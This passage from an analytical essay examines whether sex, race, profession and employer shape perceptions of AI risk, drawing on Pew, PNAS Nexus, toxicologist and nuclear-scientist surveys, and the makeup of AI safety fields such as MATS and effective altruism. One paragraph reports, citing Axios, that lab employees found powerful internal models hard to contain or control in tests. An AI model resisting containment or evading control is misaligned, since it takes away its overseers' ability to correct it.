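A review by the economist Julie Nelson casts doubt on a simpler explanation, that women dislike risk more than men do. Kahan thought that Nelson "pretty much demolishes" it. The size of the difference between men and women varied greatly from one setting to another, which is odd if it reflects a general trait. It also changed when experimenters altered the situation, for instance by making people more or less aware of stereotypes about their sex. Nelson suspected that economists kept finding that women were more cautious partly because they expected to.

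Kahan's data on taxes and gun laws support one of Nelson's claims, that men look bolder only when the list of risks leaves out the ones that frighten men.

Evidence from outside the United States is mixed. Flynn and colleagues cite a Canadian survey in which women gave higher risk ratings than men to 37 of 38 hazards; the exception was heart pacemakers. The difference is less consistent when studies measure willingness to take risks instead of how dangerous people think things are. *Cross-national Dataset on Psychological, Cognitive, and Contextual Factors of Entrepreneurial Behavior* compared 541 business students in Mexico, Peru, Ecuador, Paraguay and Colombia and mostly found no significant difference between men and women. However, business students of either sex may be bolder than average, and with only 42 students in Colombia, for example, the study could have missed a real difference.

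### Does the pattern hold for AI?

Women rate AI as riskier than men do. The most detailed evidence on why comes from a January 2026 paper in PNAS Nexus by the political scientists Sophie Borwein and Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues. They surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 through a YouGov panel that people choose to join (Hedrih, 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*).

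In a survey reported in The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweighed its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, a difference about as large as the one between women's and men's views on international trade. Both averages are below the midpoint of 5, so women also leaned slightly towards disagreeing, though less than men did.

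The first cause the researchers suspected was risk aversion. They offered people a hypothetical choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000, and counted those who chose the $1,000 as risk-averse. More women than men were risk-averse. Among people who preferred the gamble, women and men rated AI about equally risky, and a clear gap appeared only among the risk-averse. The second suspected cause was exposure to automation, since women hold many of the clerical and administrative jobs that software might replace. Exposure can't fully explain the gap, because women saw more risk than men at the same level of education, and Fortune (2026) reports that they did so whether AI was likely to help with their jobs or automate them.

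*Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, reports an experiment that tested the role of uncertainty. Respondents read about a company considering generative AI, and the researchers varied the chance that adopting it would create more jobs at the company than it destroyed. When the chance was 30%, women's support for adoption averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98. When a net gain in jobs was certain, the gap disappeared. Women's support for government intervention also rose as the benefits became less certain.

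The experiment is the best part of the study because respondents didn't choose which version they read. It suggests that women object to risking other people's jobs rather than to AI in particular. This fits Nelson's argument better than it first appears to, since a fixed dislike of technology among women would not disappear when one number in a story changed. But the story was about employment at a single company, and a promise of new jobs would not reassure someone worried about surveillance or a runaway system. The answers also date from 2023, when far fewer people had used AI tools.

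Unfamiliarity with AI may also contribute. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* reports that women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what AI's benefits were. Magistro attributed part of the gap to women's long exclusion from science and engineering. If so, the gap might not exist among people who work in AI.

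Political views relate differently to perceived risk from AI than to perceived risk from the hazards in the older surveys. Conservatives worry less about the environment, and conservative white men worry least, but *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in AI that makes medical diagnoses. The tendency was weaker and not statistically significant for AI in general. Yet men in the same survey saw significantly less risk than women in all three cases.

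Identity-protective cognition does not easily explain the public's views on AI. The theory attributed the white male effect to the conservatism of many white men, or to a closely related outlook. But conservatism pushes people towards more worry about AI, and men still worry less. Something else must be keeping men's ratings down, and uncertainty about jobs is the explanation with the best experimental support so far.

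### Is existential risk a white man's worry?

Crawford suggested that affluent white men fear superintelligence because little else threatens them. One can test part of this without asking about AI. If people who face few everyday dangers worry most about dangers that would affect everyone, white men's risk ratings for global hazards should be at least as high as other people's.

These surveys give no sign that white men are especially worried about threats to all of humanity. In Flynn and colleagues' survey, ozone depletion and nuclear waste were among the hazards where white men differed most from everyone else in how often they answered "high risk". In the 1997–98 survey, white men also rated asteroids, which threaten everyone about equally, lower than the other groups did, though people in general didn't think asteroids were very dangerous.

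Surveys about AI also suggest that men as a whole are no more afraid of a machine takeover than women are. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, which surveyed about 1,150 people, women scored higher than men on fear that machines will revolt (3.10 against 2.95), while men scored higher on fear of losing their jobs to AI (2.95 against 2.83). Both differences are tiny and only just statistically significant, and the second conflicts with Borwein and colleagues' finding that women were more likely to stress job losses.

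*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) uses British data to show what share of the people who named each AI risk were women. Women made up 52% of the roughly 2,800 managerial and clerical respondents, which gives a rough baseline for comparing these shares.

| Risk of AI | People who named it | Share who were women |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to mental health | 490 | 57% |
| Terrorism | 965 | 56% |
| Job displacement | 1,864 | 54% |
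| Loss of human agency | 1,400 | 51% |
| Disinformation | 1,402 | 50% |
| Data privacy | 1,205 | 49% |
| Bias | 676 | 46% |

Men were somewhat more likely than women to name bias, which is in the bottom row. Critics of the field would probably have expected it at the top, since they think the field's men overlook bias. Men and women were about equally likely to name loss of human agency. Loss of agency to machines is not the same as extinction, and someone may name bias because it is in the news rather than because they fear it. Still, these answers do not fit the view that women worry about discrimination and men about losing control.

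This fits with the polling organisation Seismic's finding that every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. A person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still rank that risk last, because they worry more about their children's schoolwork or their own job, which are nearer and more certain.

Differences by race are much less settled than differences by sex. The studies of AI anxiety, of British respondents and of attitudes to workplace AI compare women with men, so their averages for men could hide a difference between white men and Black or Asian men. The asteroid and ozone ratings do compare white men with everyone else, but they are decades old and about other hazards. So it is fairly safe to say that fear of an AI catastrophe isn't peculiar to men. It probably isn't peculiar to white people either, given how consistently white men have rated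 other hazards low, but the evidence for this is indirect.

A narrower version of Crawford's remark could still be right. The people who worked out the argument that superintelligence might destroy humanity, funded research on it and spoke about it on stage may well have been mostly affluent white men. But most affluent white men did none of those things. In the older surveys, well-educated white men with good incomes were especially likely to trust engineers and to think that technology's benefits outweighed its risks. A man from that group who decides that engineers are about to build something that could kill everyone is going against the group's usual opinion, so his sex and race are a poor explanation for his view.

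## Do experts' judgments of risk differ by sex, race and employer?

If women worry more about AI because they are less familiar with it, the gap between women and men should shrink among specialists. Surveys of specialists can also test whether profession affects people's judgments of AI's dangers more than sex or race does, as the theory of identity-protective cognition predicts.

### Toxicologists and nuclear scientists

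Toxicologists study whether substances harm people, so they share some training in judging risk. In January 1994, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues sent a questionnaire to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). The 312 who completed it, two thirds of them men, rated 29 hazards on a four-point scale like the one Flynn and colleagues used with the American public.

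Women were more likely than men to call the risk moderate or high for 27 of the 29 hazards. Men were slightly more likely to do so for burning fossil fuels, and there was no difference for chemical pollution in the workplace. Expertise might narrow the gap, since it was widest for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors, about which a toxicologist may know little more than other scientists do. But women also had consistently more negative attitudes to chemicals, which are toxicologists' main subject.

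Judgments also differed by employer. Toxicologists in industry, 37% of the sample, viewed chemicals more favourably than those in universities. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil et al.) had already found differences between industry, university and government toxicologists in the United States, and *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) repeated the research in Canada. In both countries, industry toxicologists thought chemicals more benign. Their jobs may have changed their views, or people who already thought chemicals safe may have been more willing to work for chemical companies. Surveys taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

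When the Canadian researchers asked toxicologists to evaluate scientific data about particular chemicals, the toxicologists' answers also correlated with their sex and general worldviews.

*Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), by Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, is more useful for thinking about AI because it separated the effect of scientists' sex from the effect of their field. It used a large postal survey of biological and physical scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, all randomly chosen members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than women did, and neither scientific training nor attitudes to nature and technology explained the difference. Life scientists also saw more risk than physical scientists, but this effect was additional to that of sex, so the gap between men and women did not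 arise just because more women were biologists.

Differences in risk judgments between scientific fields may partly reflect who employed the scientists. New Mexico has two nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, and some of the physical scientists may have been judging the industry they worked in.

Scientists' field also mattered in nanotechnology, which uses materials engineered at the scale of molecules. Powell (2007), in *New Risk or Old Risk, High Risk or No Risk?*, interviewed a small number of American scientists. Those who developed the materials generally saw no new or substantial risks, while those who studied effects on health and the environment were more likely to consider the risks new and uncertain. AI developers and safety researchers are divided in much the same way. This division could arise without any effect of sex or race, because people who expect harm may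 choose to study it, and people who study it will come across more of it.

### Do experts see less risk than other people?

Canadian toxicologists rated every hazard as far less risky than the Canadian public did. Findings like this have encouraged the view that experts worry less about risk in general. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* links scientists' lower level of worry to the white male effect.

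Other researchers doubt that expertise itself explains why experts and the public judge risk differently. The 1970s study that made this contrast famous questioned only 15 experts. Rowe and Wright reviewed nine studies in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001) and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. They criticized the more recent studies for not separating expertise from demographic differences. If two thirds of toxicologists are men but only half of the public are, for example, part of the difference between toxicologists' judgments and the public's is just a difference between men and women.

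Experts and the public may also have different things in mind when they rate a risk. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1998 finding by the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg that attitudes and moral values affected people's views of hazards such as nuclear waste more than cognitive factors did. Scientific American points out that some objections to geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming) have more to do with who would control it than with whether it is safe. An engineer could be right that a system rarely fails and still not have answered that objection.

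### A survey of American AI experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison for AI. For this report, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024. Pew found them by listing authors and speakers at 21 conferences, including large research meetings, trade shows and conferences on AI ethics.

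Only 12% of the people on the list took part. Nobody knows the makeup of American AI experts, so Pew couldn't weight the answers to match it, and the results describe only the people who replied. Of those, 74% were men and 21% were women. Two thirds worked at universities, 21% worked at companies, and 40% were students. Pew also surveyed 5,410 American adults and weighted their answers to match the population.

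| | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| Expect a negative effect | 12% | 23% | 32% | 37% |
| Are more excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| Are more concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |
| Think AI is more likely to benefit than harm them | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |
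| Think they will one day trust AI with important decisions | 58% | 30% | 18% | 9% |

The gap between men and women is wider among experts than among the public in every row. On the first question, it is 27 percentage points among experts and 10 among the public. The expert sample included only about 210 women, but if it had been random, the true gap would probably still be between 20 and 34 points.

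This is evidence against the idea that women worry about AI because they are less familiar with it, since nearly all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot. Unfamiliarity may also explain less of the public's views than it used to, since Pew Research Center (2026) reports that American men and women are now equally likely to say they use chatbots.

Profession still made a large difference. Women who worked on AI were more likely than men in the public to expect a positive effect (36% against 22%), and twice as likely to be more excited than concerned (30% against 15%). The share expecting a positive effect was higher among experts than among the public, by 41 points for men and 24 points for women.

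Identity-protective cognition predicted such a difference, but it doesn't obviously explain why the difference is so much larger among men, unless men gain more status from the work. Selection would also produce the pattern, since people who expect AI to do good are more likely to make a career of it.

Rowe and Wright's objection applies here because most of the experts were men. But if half of the experts had been women, with the same views as the women who replied, the share of experts expecting a positive effect would have fallen from 56% to about 50%, which is still about 33 points above the public's 17%.

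### Do women and men in AI do different work?

Women may be more worried than men in Pew's sample because they work in different subfields. The conferences included FAccT and another specialist meeting on AI ethics, and researchers who document discrimination by software are likely to be less optimistic about AI than those who make models faster. Pew did not publish the answers by subfield, so we cannot compare women and men who do the same kind of work.

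For differences in subfield to explain the whole gap between the shares of men (63%) and women (36%) who expected AI to have a positive effect, 43% of the women would have to be ethics researchers. That estimate assumes the extreme case in which no man in the sample worked on ethics and no ethics researcher was optimistic, and that women in other subfields were as optimistic as men. If a fifth of ethics researchers were optimistic, which is more realistic, more than 60% of the women would have to work on ethics.

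Shares that high are unlikely, because ethics conferences are tiny compared with NeurIPS and the other large meetings on Pew's list. Subfield probably explains only part of the gap, as Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic found for nuclear risk. Other differences between the men's and women's jobs, such as seniority, could explain more of it.

### Which dangers worry them?

Pew asked both groups how concerned they were about particular problems. The table shows the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned, and what Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports about differences between male and female experts. Some figures may be off by a percentage point because they are sums of rounded shares.

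| Concern | Experts | Public | Women and men among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% | Women far more concerned |
| AI impersonating people | 65% | 78% | Similar |
| Misuse of personal information | 60% | 70% | Women far more concerned |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% | Women far more concerned |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% | 45% of women, 35% of men |
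| Job loss | 25% | 56% | Similar |

Women in AI were much more worried about bias than men in the field were, even though men and women in the public mostly had similar concerns. Critics would expect this result, and it is some of the best evidence that a field with more women would pay more attention to discrimination.

Personal exposure explains the other results less well. Inaccurate information can mislead a man as easily as a woman, yet women were far more worried about it. They were no more worried than men about losing jobs to AI. Women in the field seem to have a broader distrust of how AI systems handle information, which includes concern about bias.

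The experts were also as concerned as the public about bias, although three quarters of them were men, but they were much less worried about jobs. The claim that AI experts neglect ordinary people's problems therefore has more support on unemployment than on discrimination.

### Is experts' optimism a white male attitude?

Pew could not report experts' views by race because only 2% of the sample were Black and 5% Hispanic, or about 20 and 50 people. Pew also interviewed 30 experts, chosen to include similar numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, but 30 interviews are too few to show how common any view is. One Black expert said that the people excited about AI were mainly "straight White men or men of color", which suggests that enthusiasm differs more by sex than by race.

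White men nevertheless cannot account for all of the experts' optimism. Half of the experts in the sample were Asian and only 32% were white, about half the white share in Krafft and colleagues' 2019 surveys. Pew warns that its sample was not designed to measure the workforce. Even if all the white experts were men and all of them expected AI to have a positive effect, at least 35% of the other experts would have had to expect the same to reach the overall figure of 56%. That is double the share among the public.

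Among the public, 54% of white adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47% of Black adults, 47% of Hispanic adults and 28% of Asian adults. This reverses the pattern in the older surveys of pollution and radiation, where white people usually reported less risk than others. Age may be part of the reason, because older Americans worry more about AI and white Americans are older on average. Pew doesn't report white men separately from white women, so a white male effect could still exist if white men were much less concerned than white women.

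The figures for Asian adults matter more for the field because many AI researchers are Asian. Among the public, 31% of Asian adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, about twice the share of white or Black adults (15% each). Pew's Asian respondents were mostly English speakers, and people who move to the United States to work in technology may differ from other Asian Americans. Even if the public had the same racial mix as the experts and each group kept its views, the share expecting a positive effect would rise only from 17% to about 24%, which would leave most of the gap between the public and the experts.

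### University and company experts

Among company experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of university experts. This difference was smaller than the one between men and women. Pew did not separate the effects of sex and employer, so some of the eight points could be due to sex if companies employed fewer women.

Employers mattered much more when Pew asked about companies. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. The two groups were closer in their distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI (56% and 48%). This fits identity-protective cognition well, since company experts defended their own employers' conduct more than they defended the technology. They may also have had information that outsiders lacked, but that information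 could just as easily have made them more worried.

The "company" category is broad. The conferences included trade shows for finance, healthcare and computer hardware, so many of these experts may never have worked on the most capable models.

### Whose views does AI design reflect?

Pew asked experts how well the people who design AI take account of different groups' experiences and views. Most thought designers did this at least somewhat well for men (75%) and white adults (73%). Far fewer thought so for Asian adults (50%), women (44%), Black adults (27%) or Hispanic adults (25%).

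Half of the male experts said that designers took women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 27% of the female experts. For Black adults' views, the figures were 30% and 17%. But women were more likely than men to think that designers served men and white adults well, so they saw a much bigger imbalance between groups.

These are opinions about designers rather than measurements of what designers do, but they suggest a problem for the demographic explanation. If designers mainly reflected people like themselves, a field with so many Asian researchers should represent Asian views about as well as white ones. Experts thought it didn't. One white expert told Pew's interviewers that bias came from data collected online, mostly in wealthy white countries, and from designers' ignorance of its sources. Replacing the designers would not by itself change that data, although different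 designers might notice the problem sooner. (The question was about Asian adults in general, whose views may have little in common with those of a researcher from Beijing.)

### Do practitioners care less about ethics?

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch et al., 2022) compared how important values such as fairness, privacy and safety were to 175 AI practitioners, a representative sample of 743 Americans, and 755 people who do paid tasks online. Practitioners considered these values less important than the representative sample did. Women and Black respondents considered them more important than other respondents did.

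Only about a tenth of the respondents were practitioners, so the findings on sex and race mainly describe people outside AI and support the critics less than they appear to. Politically liberal people were the most likely to put fairness first, which surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be people who had experienced discrimination. This counts against the argument that developers neglect bias because they have never suffered from it, and suggests that political outlook matters more.

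More recently, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 practitioners about the software their own employers make, including software that doesn't use AI. They were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. About 57% said their employer's software raised at least some ethical issues. Women and members of other marginalised groups tended to report such issues more often, which the researchers interpreted as greater sensitivity to ethics.

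The sample makes that hard to establish. White men from richer countries made up 29% of it, and Black women from poorer countries, mainly in Africa, made up 28%. Comparing men with women therefore often meant comparing European or American workplaces with African ones. The women may have noticed more problems in similar software, or their employers may have made worse software.

Other answers also suggest that the workplaces differed. Women and Black respondents were more likely than men and white respondents to say that their induction had covered ethics and that colleagues valued their opinions on it. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that sex, race and country overlap heavily in their data. They tested some combinations, but these tests can't separate influences that nearly always occur together.

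The evidence of commercial pressure was more direct. Among people who said their employer's top priority was meeting deadlines, 14 of 22 thought this priority interfered with ethics, as did 14 of the 25 who said it was satisfying investors. These numbers are small, but such pressures would affect any employee.

### A German comparison

Brauner and colleagues compared 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person read 15 statements about AI's future, drawn at random from 71, and rated them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall desirability. On a scale from −100 to +100, experts' average risk rating was 19 and the public's was 35.

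Whether someone was an expert accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's risk ratings. Some of that 2% may reflect demographics rather than expertise, because 78% of the experts were men, compared with about 48% of the public, and the experts were much younger. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks in experts' overall judgments and twice as much in the public's.

The experts were mostly male academics. In rating particular statements, they thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control within ten years, and much more likely that it would favour certain groups of people. These ratings do not fit the idea that men fear superintelligence and overlook discrimination.

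### Do developers underrate AI's dangers because of who they are?

AI experts are less worried than the public overall. In Pew's survey, 20% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 35% of the public. But experts worried at least as much as the public about bias and inaccurate information.

Sex explains a small part of the difference. If half of the experts had been women, and the additional women had thought like those already in the field, the share expecting a positive effect would have been only about six percentage points lower. Race, and whiteness in particular, appears to explain little. Most of the difference comes from something that male and female experts share, such as knowledge, self-interest or the optimism that drew them to AI. The underrating claim is therefore mostly wrong about demography, although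 it is right that men and women in the field disagree widely.

It is much harder to show that experts' estimates are too low. The public could be overestimating AI's dangers, as toxicologists often think it overestimates the dangers of chemicals. Experts' estimates are also not always reassuring. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

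A breakdown of such estimates by sex and region would be a better test of the demographic claim, but Pew did not publish one for its question about major harm. In an earlier survey by Grace and others, from 2016, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. That is a big disagreement about timing, but it doesn't show which group thought the technology more dangerous.

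The strongest evidence against the underrating claim comes from employees at the companies. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

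The many alarmed employees could still be a minority of the staff, women at the companies may have been more alarmed than men, and safety researchers may be overrepresented among the worried. But the labs' technical staff appear to be at least as male as the experts Pew surveyed in 2024, and 63% of the male experts in that survey expected AI to be good for the country. If being male blinded developers to AI's dangers, few employees at these companies should be alarmed. Employees seem instead to have responded to what they saw the models do.

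## Do men and women in AI safety want to study different problems?

People in AI safety are among those most worried about an AI catastrophe, although the white male effect might lead one to expect a mostly male field to be unusually calm about danger. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a conference for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median answer was 25%, compared with the 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey by Grace and others. The conference question covered every cause of extinction, but differences between the two groups of respondents probably explain more of the gap.

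### Why a mostly male field can be so worried

The likely explanation is that many people join AI safety because they are already worried about AI, so the average for all men is a poor guide to the views of the few who join. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and only 3% named existential risk as their top worry. AI research is also mostly male, but people don't have to be worried about AI to enter it. Even 3% of such a large profession could fill many of the jobs in a field as small as AI safety.

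A large average difference between men and women also leaves many men on both sides of a question. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that 16% of Californian men and 8% of Californian women supported the government's use of AI in decisions about them or their communities, so 84% of the men and 92% of the women did not. An organisation that recruited at random from Californians who did not support it would still be about 48% male.

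Even if women worry more about AI than men do, most people who join AI safety could still be men, because the field's makeup also depends on who is in a position to join. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 software engineers are men, and that 2% of the men and 3% of the women are worried enough to move into AI safety. These invented rates would produce 16 male recruits and 6 female ones, so 73% of the recruits would be men.

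There is some direct evidence that safety researchers are unusual. AE Studio (2024), in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, questioned about 125 researchers in alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions, and fewer than 15% had a strong taste for risk. Only four called themselves conservative. Kahan and colleagues traced the white male effect mainly to white men with hierarchical views, which overlap heavily with conservatism, so there is little reason to expect the effect in a field with hardly any conservatives. (Kahan's low-worry men were also individualists, and the alignment researchers did value liberty more than effective altruists did.)

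People may also become worried after they start thinking about the subject. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which used data from 2022, found that machine learning researchers who had thought more about highly capable AI were more concerned about existential risk. Their concern could be a cause or a result of that thinking. Either way, the men in AI safety differ from other men for reasons that have little to do with gender.

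The men and women selected into a field may still disagree with each other. Adams and Funk (2011), in *Beyond the Glass Ceiling*, surveyed directors of listed Swedish companies. They asked how much of an imagined million-kronor prize the directors would invest for two years, with equal chances of doubling the investment and losing half of it. Women in general tend to be more cautious than men about such gambles, but among 499 directors the women were slightly bolder. The female directors still cared more than the men about other people's welfare and less about power, as women in the wider population do. Selection had reversed one difference between the sexes and left another intact, so only evidence from AI safety can show which differences remain there.

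### About a dozen women in alignment research

Women in AE Studio's survey were more likely than men to think that alignment research should draw on more disciplines. They were slightly less likely to see alignment as fundamentally about controlling AI systems rather than coexisting with them. They were also slightly less likely to think that researchers need a background in a subject like computer science, mathematics or physics.

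Differences like these could affect which threat models researchers work on. Someone who thinks in terms of control may ask how a system could escape its operators, while someone who thinks in terms of coexistence may ask what would bring people and AI systems into conflict. But both questions are about highly capable AI. The results give no sign that the women wanted to work on biased lending or police software, the kinds of problems Crawford complained were neglected.

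Many men shared the women's view on disciplines. More than 55% of all the alignment researchers surveyed agreed that their field should be more multidisciplinary. Since about nine in ten respondents were men, at least half of the men must have agreed, even if every woman did. Respondents also underestimated their colleagues' support for the idea. A field could therefore neglect other disciplines because its members misjudge one another's views, and adding women wouldn't necessarily correct that.

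All these comparisons rest on very few women. With nearly nine men for every woman, a sample of 125 includes only about a dozen women. If six of twelve women held some view, the true share among similar women could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%.

AE Studio recruited nearly everyone by posting on two online forums popular with effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Some of the people who took part were established in the field. Of the alignment researchers, 18% said they led or helped lead an organisation, and about three quarters had done alignment research for more than a year. Researchers who don't read those forums had little chance of taking part.

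AE Studio also used forum posts to recruit about 250 effective altruists for a parallel survey, and concluded that they considered AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. Someone involved in much larger surveys of the movement replied that this was overstated. In those surveys, global poverty was only marginally ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare was well behind both. If recruiting through forum posts produced an unrepresentative sample of effective altruists, it may have done the same with alignment researchers.

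### What applicants want to study

MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, compared the interests of a much larger sample of 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes who had given their gender. Mechanistic interpretability was the interest most skewed towards men. AI governance, which deals with the laws, institutions and company policies that constrain AI, was the most skewed towards women. Women were also more interested than men in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together. That is consistent with the preference for coexistence in AE Studio's survey.

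These are differences in rates, so men could still outnumber women among people interested in governance. The applicants included roughly three men for every woman, and women would outnumber men in governance only if they were more than about three times as likely to choose it.

Academic background may explain much of the difference. MATS noted that about 80% of people in software engineering and physics are men, while about 60% of those in the humanities are women. MATS (2026) later found that interpretability mentors gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skills when selecting fellows. An applicant with a philosophy degree might prefer governance regardless of sex. MATS's breakdown did not compare men and women with the same degree, so it cannot separate the effect of sex from that of training.

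Even if background explains the difference, the difference could still affect what the field studies. More women would bring more interest in governance, though more men with legal backgrounds would too.

### More women are applying

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers the program's four most recent applicant cohorts, ending with summer 2026. In the table, "passed" means that an applicant met the mentors' standard or, in the two older cohorts, a close equivalent.

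| Cohort | Men | Women | Women's share | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 377 | 126 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 597 | 228 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 484 | 205 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 918 | 430 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The number of women applying to MATS more than tripled. Women passed at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and a lower rate in the other two. Across all four, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed, so the shortage of women at MATS is mostly because fewer women apply. The gender data are incomplete, covering only 1,373 of the about 2,200 people who applied in summer 2026.

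It's unclear whether women's interests have changed as their numbers have grown. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts the research tracks that applicants chose in summer 2026, but doesn't separate men from women. Applicants could choose several tracks. About 76% chose empirical research (running experiments on models), and 20% chose policy and strategy.

Applicants' interests may have a limited effect on what the field studies. In the same figures, 107 of the 126 people who received offers had chosen the empirical track and 17 had chosen policy and strategy. Fellows work with particular mentors, so a large group of women keen on governance would still need mentors with places for them. In the winter 2023–24 programme, there were about 12 male mentors for every female mentor, compared with four male fellows for every female fellow. If women's interests do differ from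 men's, they will probably affect the pool of applicants sooner than the choice of projects.

The most detailed recent evidence on experienced researchers' priorities is the *Expert Survey* of 2025, in which 53 experts rated the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical safety and security research. They favoured work on early warning and monitoring, including tests for dangerous capabilities. The survey is too small to compare men and women reliably, because even if one in five of the experts were women, there would be only about 11 of them. It also covered only technical areas, so it could not show whether men or women prefer governance to technical work.

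### Effective altruists' priorities in 2022 and 2024

Effective altruism's own surveys have larger samples, but they are only indirect evidence about safety researchers.

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, reported the effective altruism movement's 2022 survey, in which about 3,000 people rated causes from 1 (no resources) to 5 (the top priority). They used regressions to examine what predicted a preference for longtermist causes, which they classified as those concerned mainly with the far future, over "neartermist" ones. Being a man predicted a stronger preference for longtermist causes, and being white predicted a slightly stronger one, after accounting for age, student status, country, time in the movement and engagement with it. Engagement had the largest effect.

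The 2024 survey, with about 1,850 responses on causes, also found that engagement was the strongest predictor. Highly engaged people would have given 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, and less engaged people 29.7%. Being a man was only marginally linked to giving those causes more, and being white was not substantially linked to it.

The two surveys measured different things, so they don't show that men's and women's priorities had converged. The 2022 score was each person's average rating of AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, minus their average rating of global poverty and mental health. Suppose a man and a woman both rate the four longtermist causes and global poverty at 4, but he rates mental health at 2 and she rates it at 4. His score is 4 − 3 = 1 and hers is 4 − 4 = 0, so he appears more longtermist even though they care equally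 about AI risk.

Something like this probably happened, because men in the 2022 survey rated both poverty and mental health lower than other respondents did. Part of their apparent preference for the far future was therefore lower concern about these two present problems.

In 2024, the organisers asked people to divide 100% of the movement's resources between longtermist causes, near-term causes that help humans, near-term causes that help animals, and everything else. People can rate every cause highly, but here they could give more to one only by giving less to another. Animals also had their own category, whereas the 2022 score left them out. The organisers also asked for ratings of individual causes in 2024, and they highlighted two differences: women and non-binary people rated climate change and mental health higher than men did.

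Both surveys also controlled for engagement, which may hide part of any difference between men and women. If interest in AI risk leads more men than women to become deeply involved, comparing equally involved men and women removes that part of the difference.

The 2022 survey may also help explain why men's priorities differed. Men were more likely to agree that the very long-term future matters most, that they were comfortable backing interventions with a small chance of a large impact, and that they would accept a greater risk of achieving nothing. White respondents' views on these ideas differed little from those of other respondents. Borwein and colleagues found that, among women in the general public, risk aversion was associated with greater worry about AI. Among effective altruists, the same caution might make women less inclined to favour spending the movement's money on AI safety,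 because they would be less willing to risk it on preventing a remote catastrophe.

Some readers of the 2022 results proposed another explanation, that people far removed from suffering find it easier to favour future generations over people in need now. This resembles Crawford's argument about affluent white men. The slight link with being white fits this explanation, but that link was much weaker than the one with engagement, and the survey did not measure hardship.

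### How much would a balanced field change?

None of this evidence gives a reliable figure for how far men's and women's interests differ within AI safety. An invented example can still show how much a difference would matter. Suppose 50% of the men and 35% of the women in a field favour a certain topic. If men make up 90% of the field, the share of all researchers who favour the topic is

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 35% = 48.5%.

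If men make up half of the field, it is

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 35% = 42.5%.

If men's share of the field fell by 40 percentage points, and men and women differed by 15 points in how many were interested in a topic, overall interest would change by 6 points (0.40 × 15). A popular topic would therefore probably stay popular even after a large change in the field's makeup, unless men and women disagreed much more than this.

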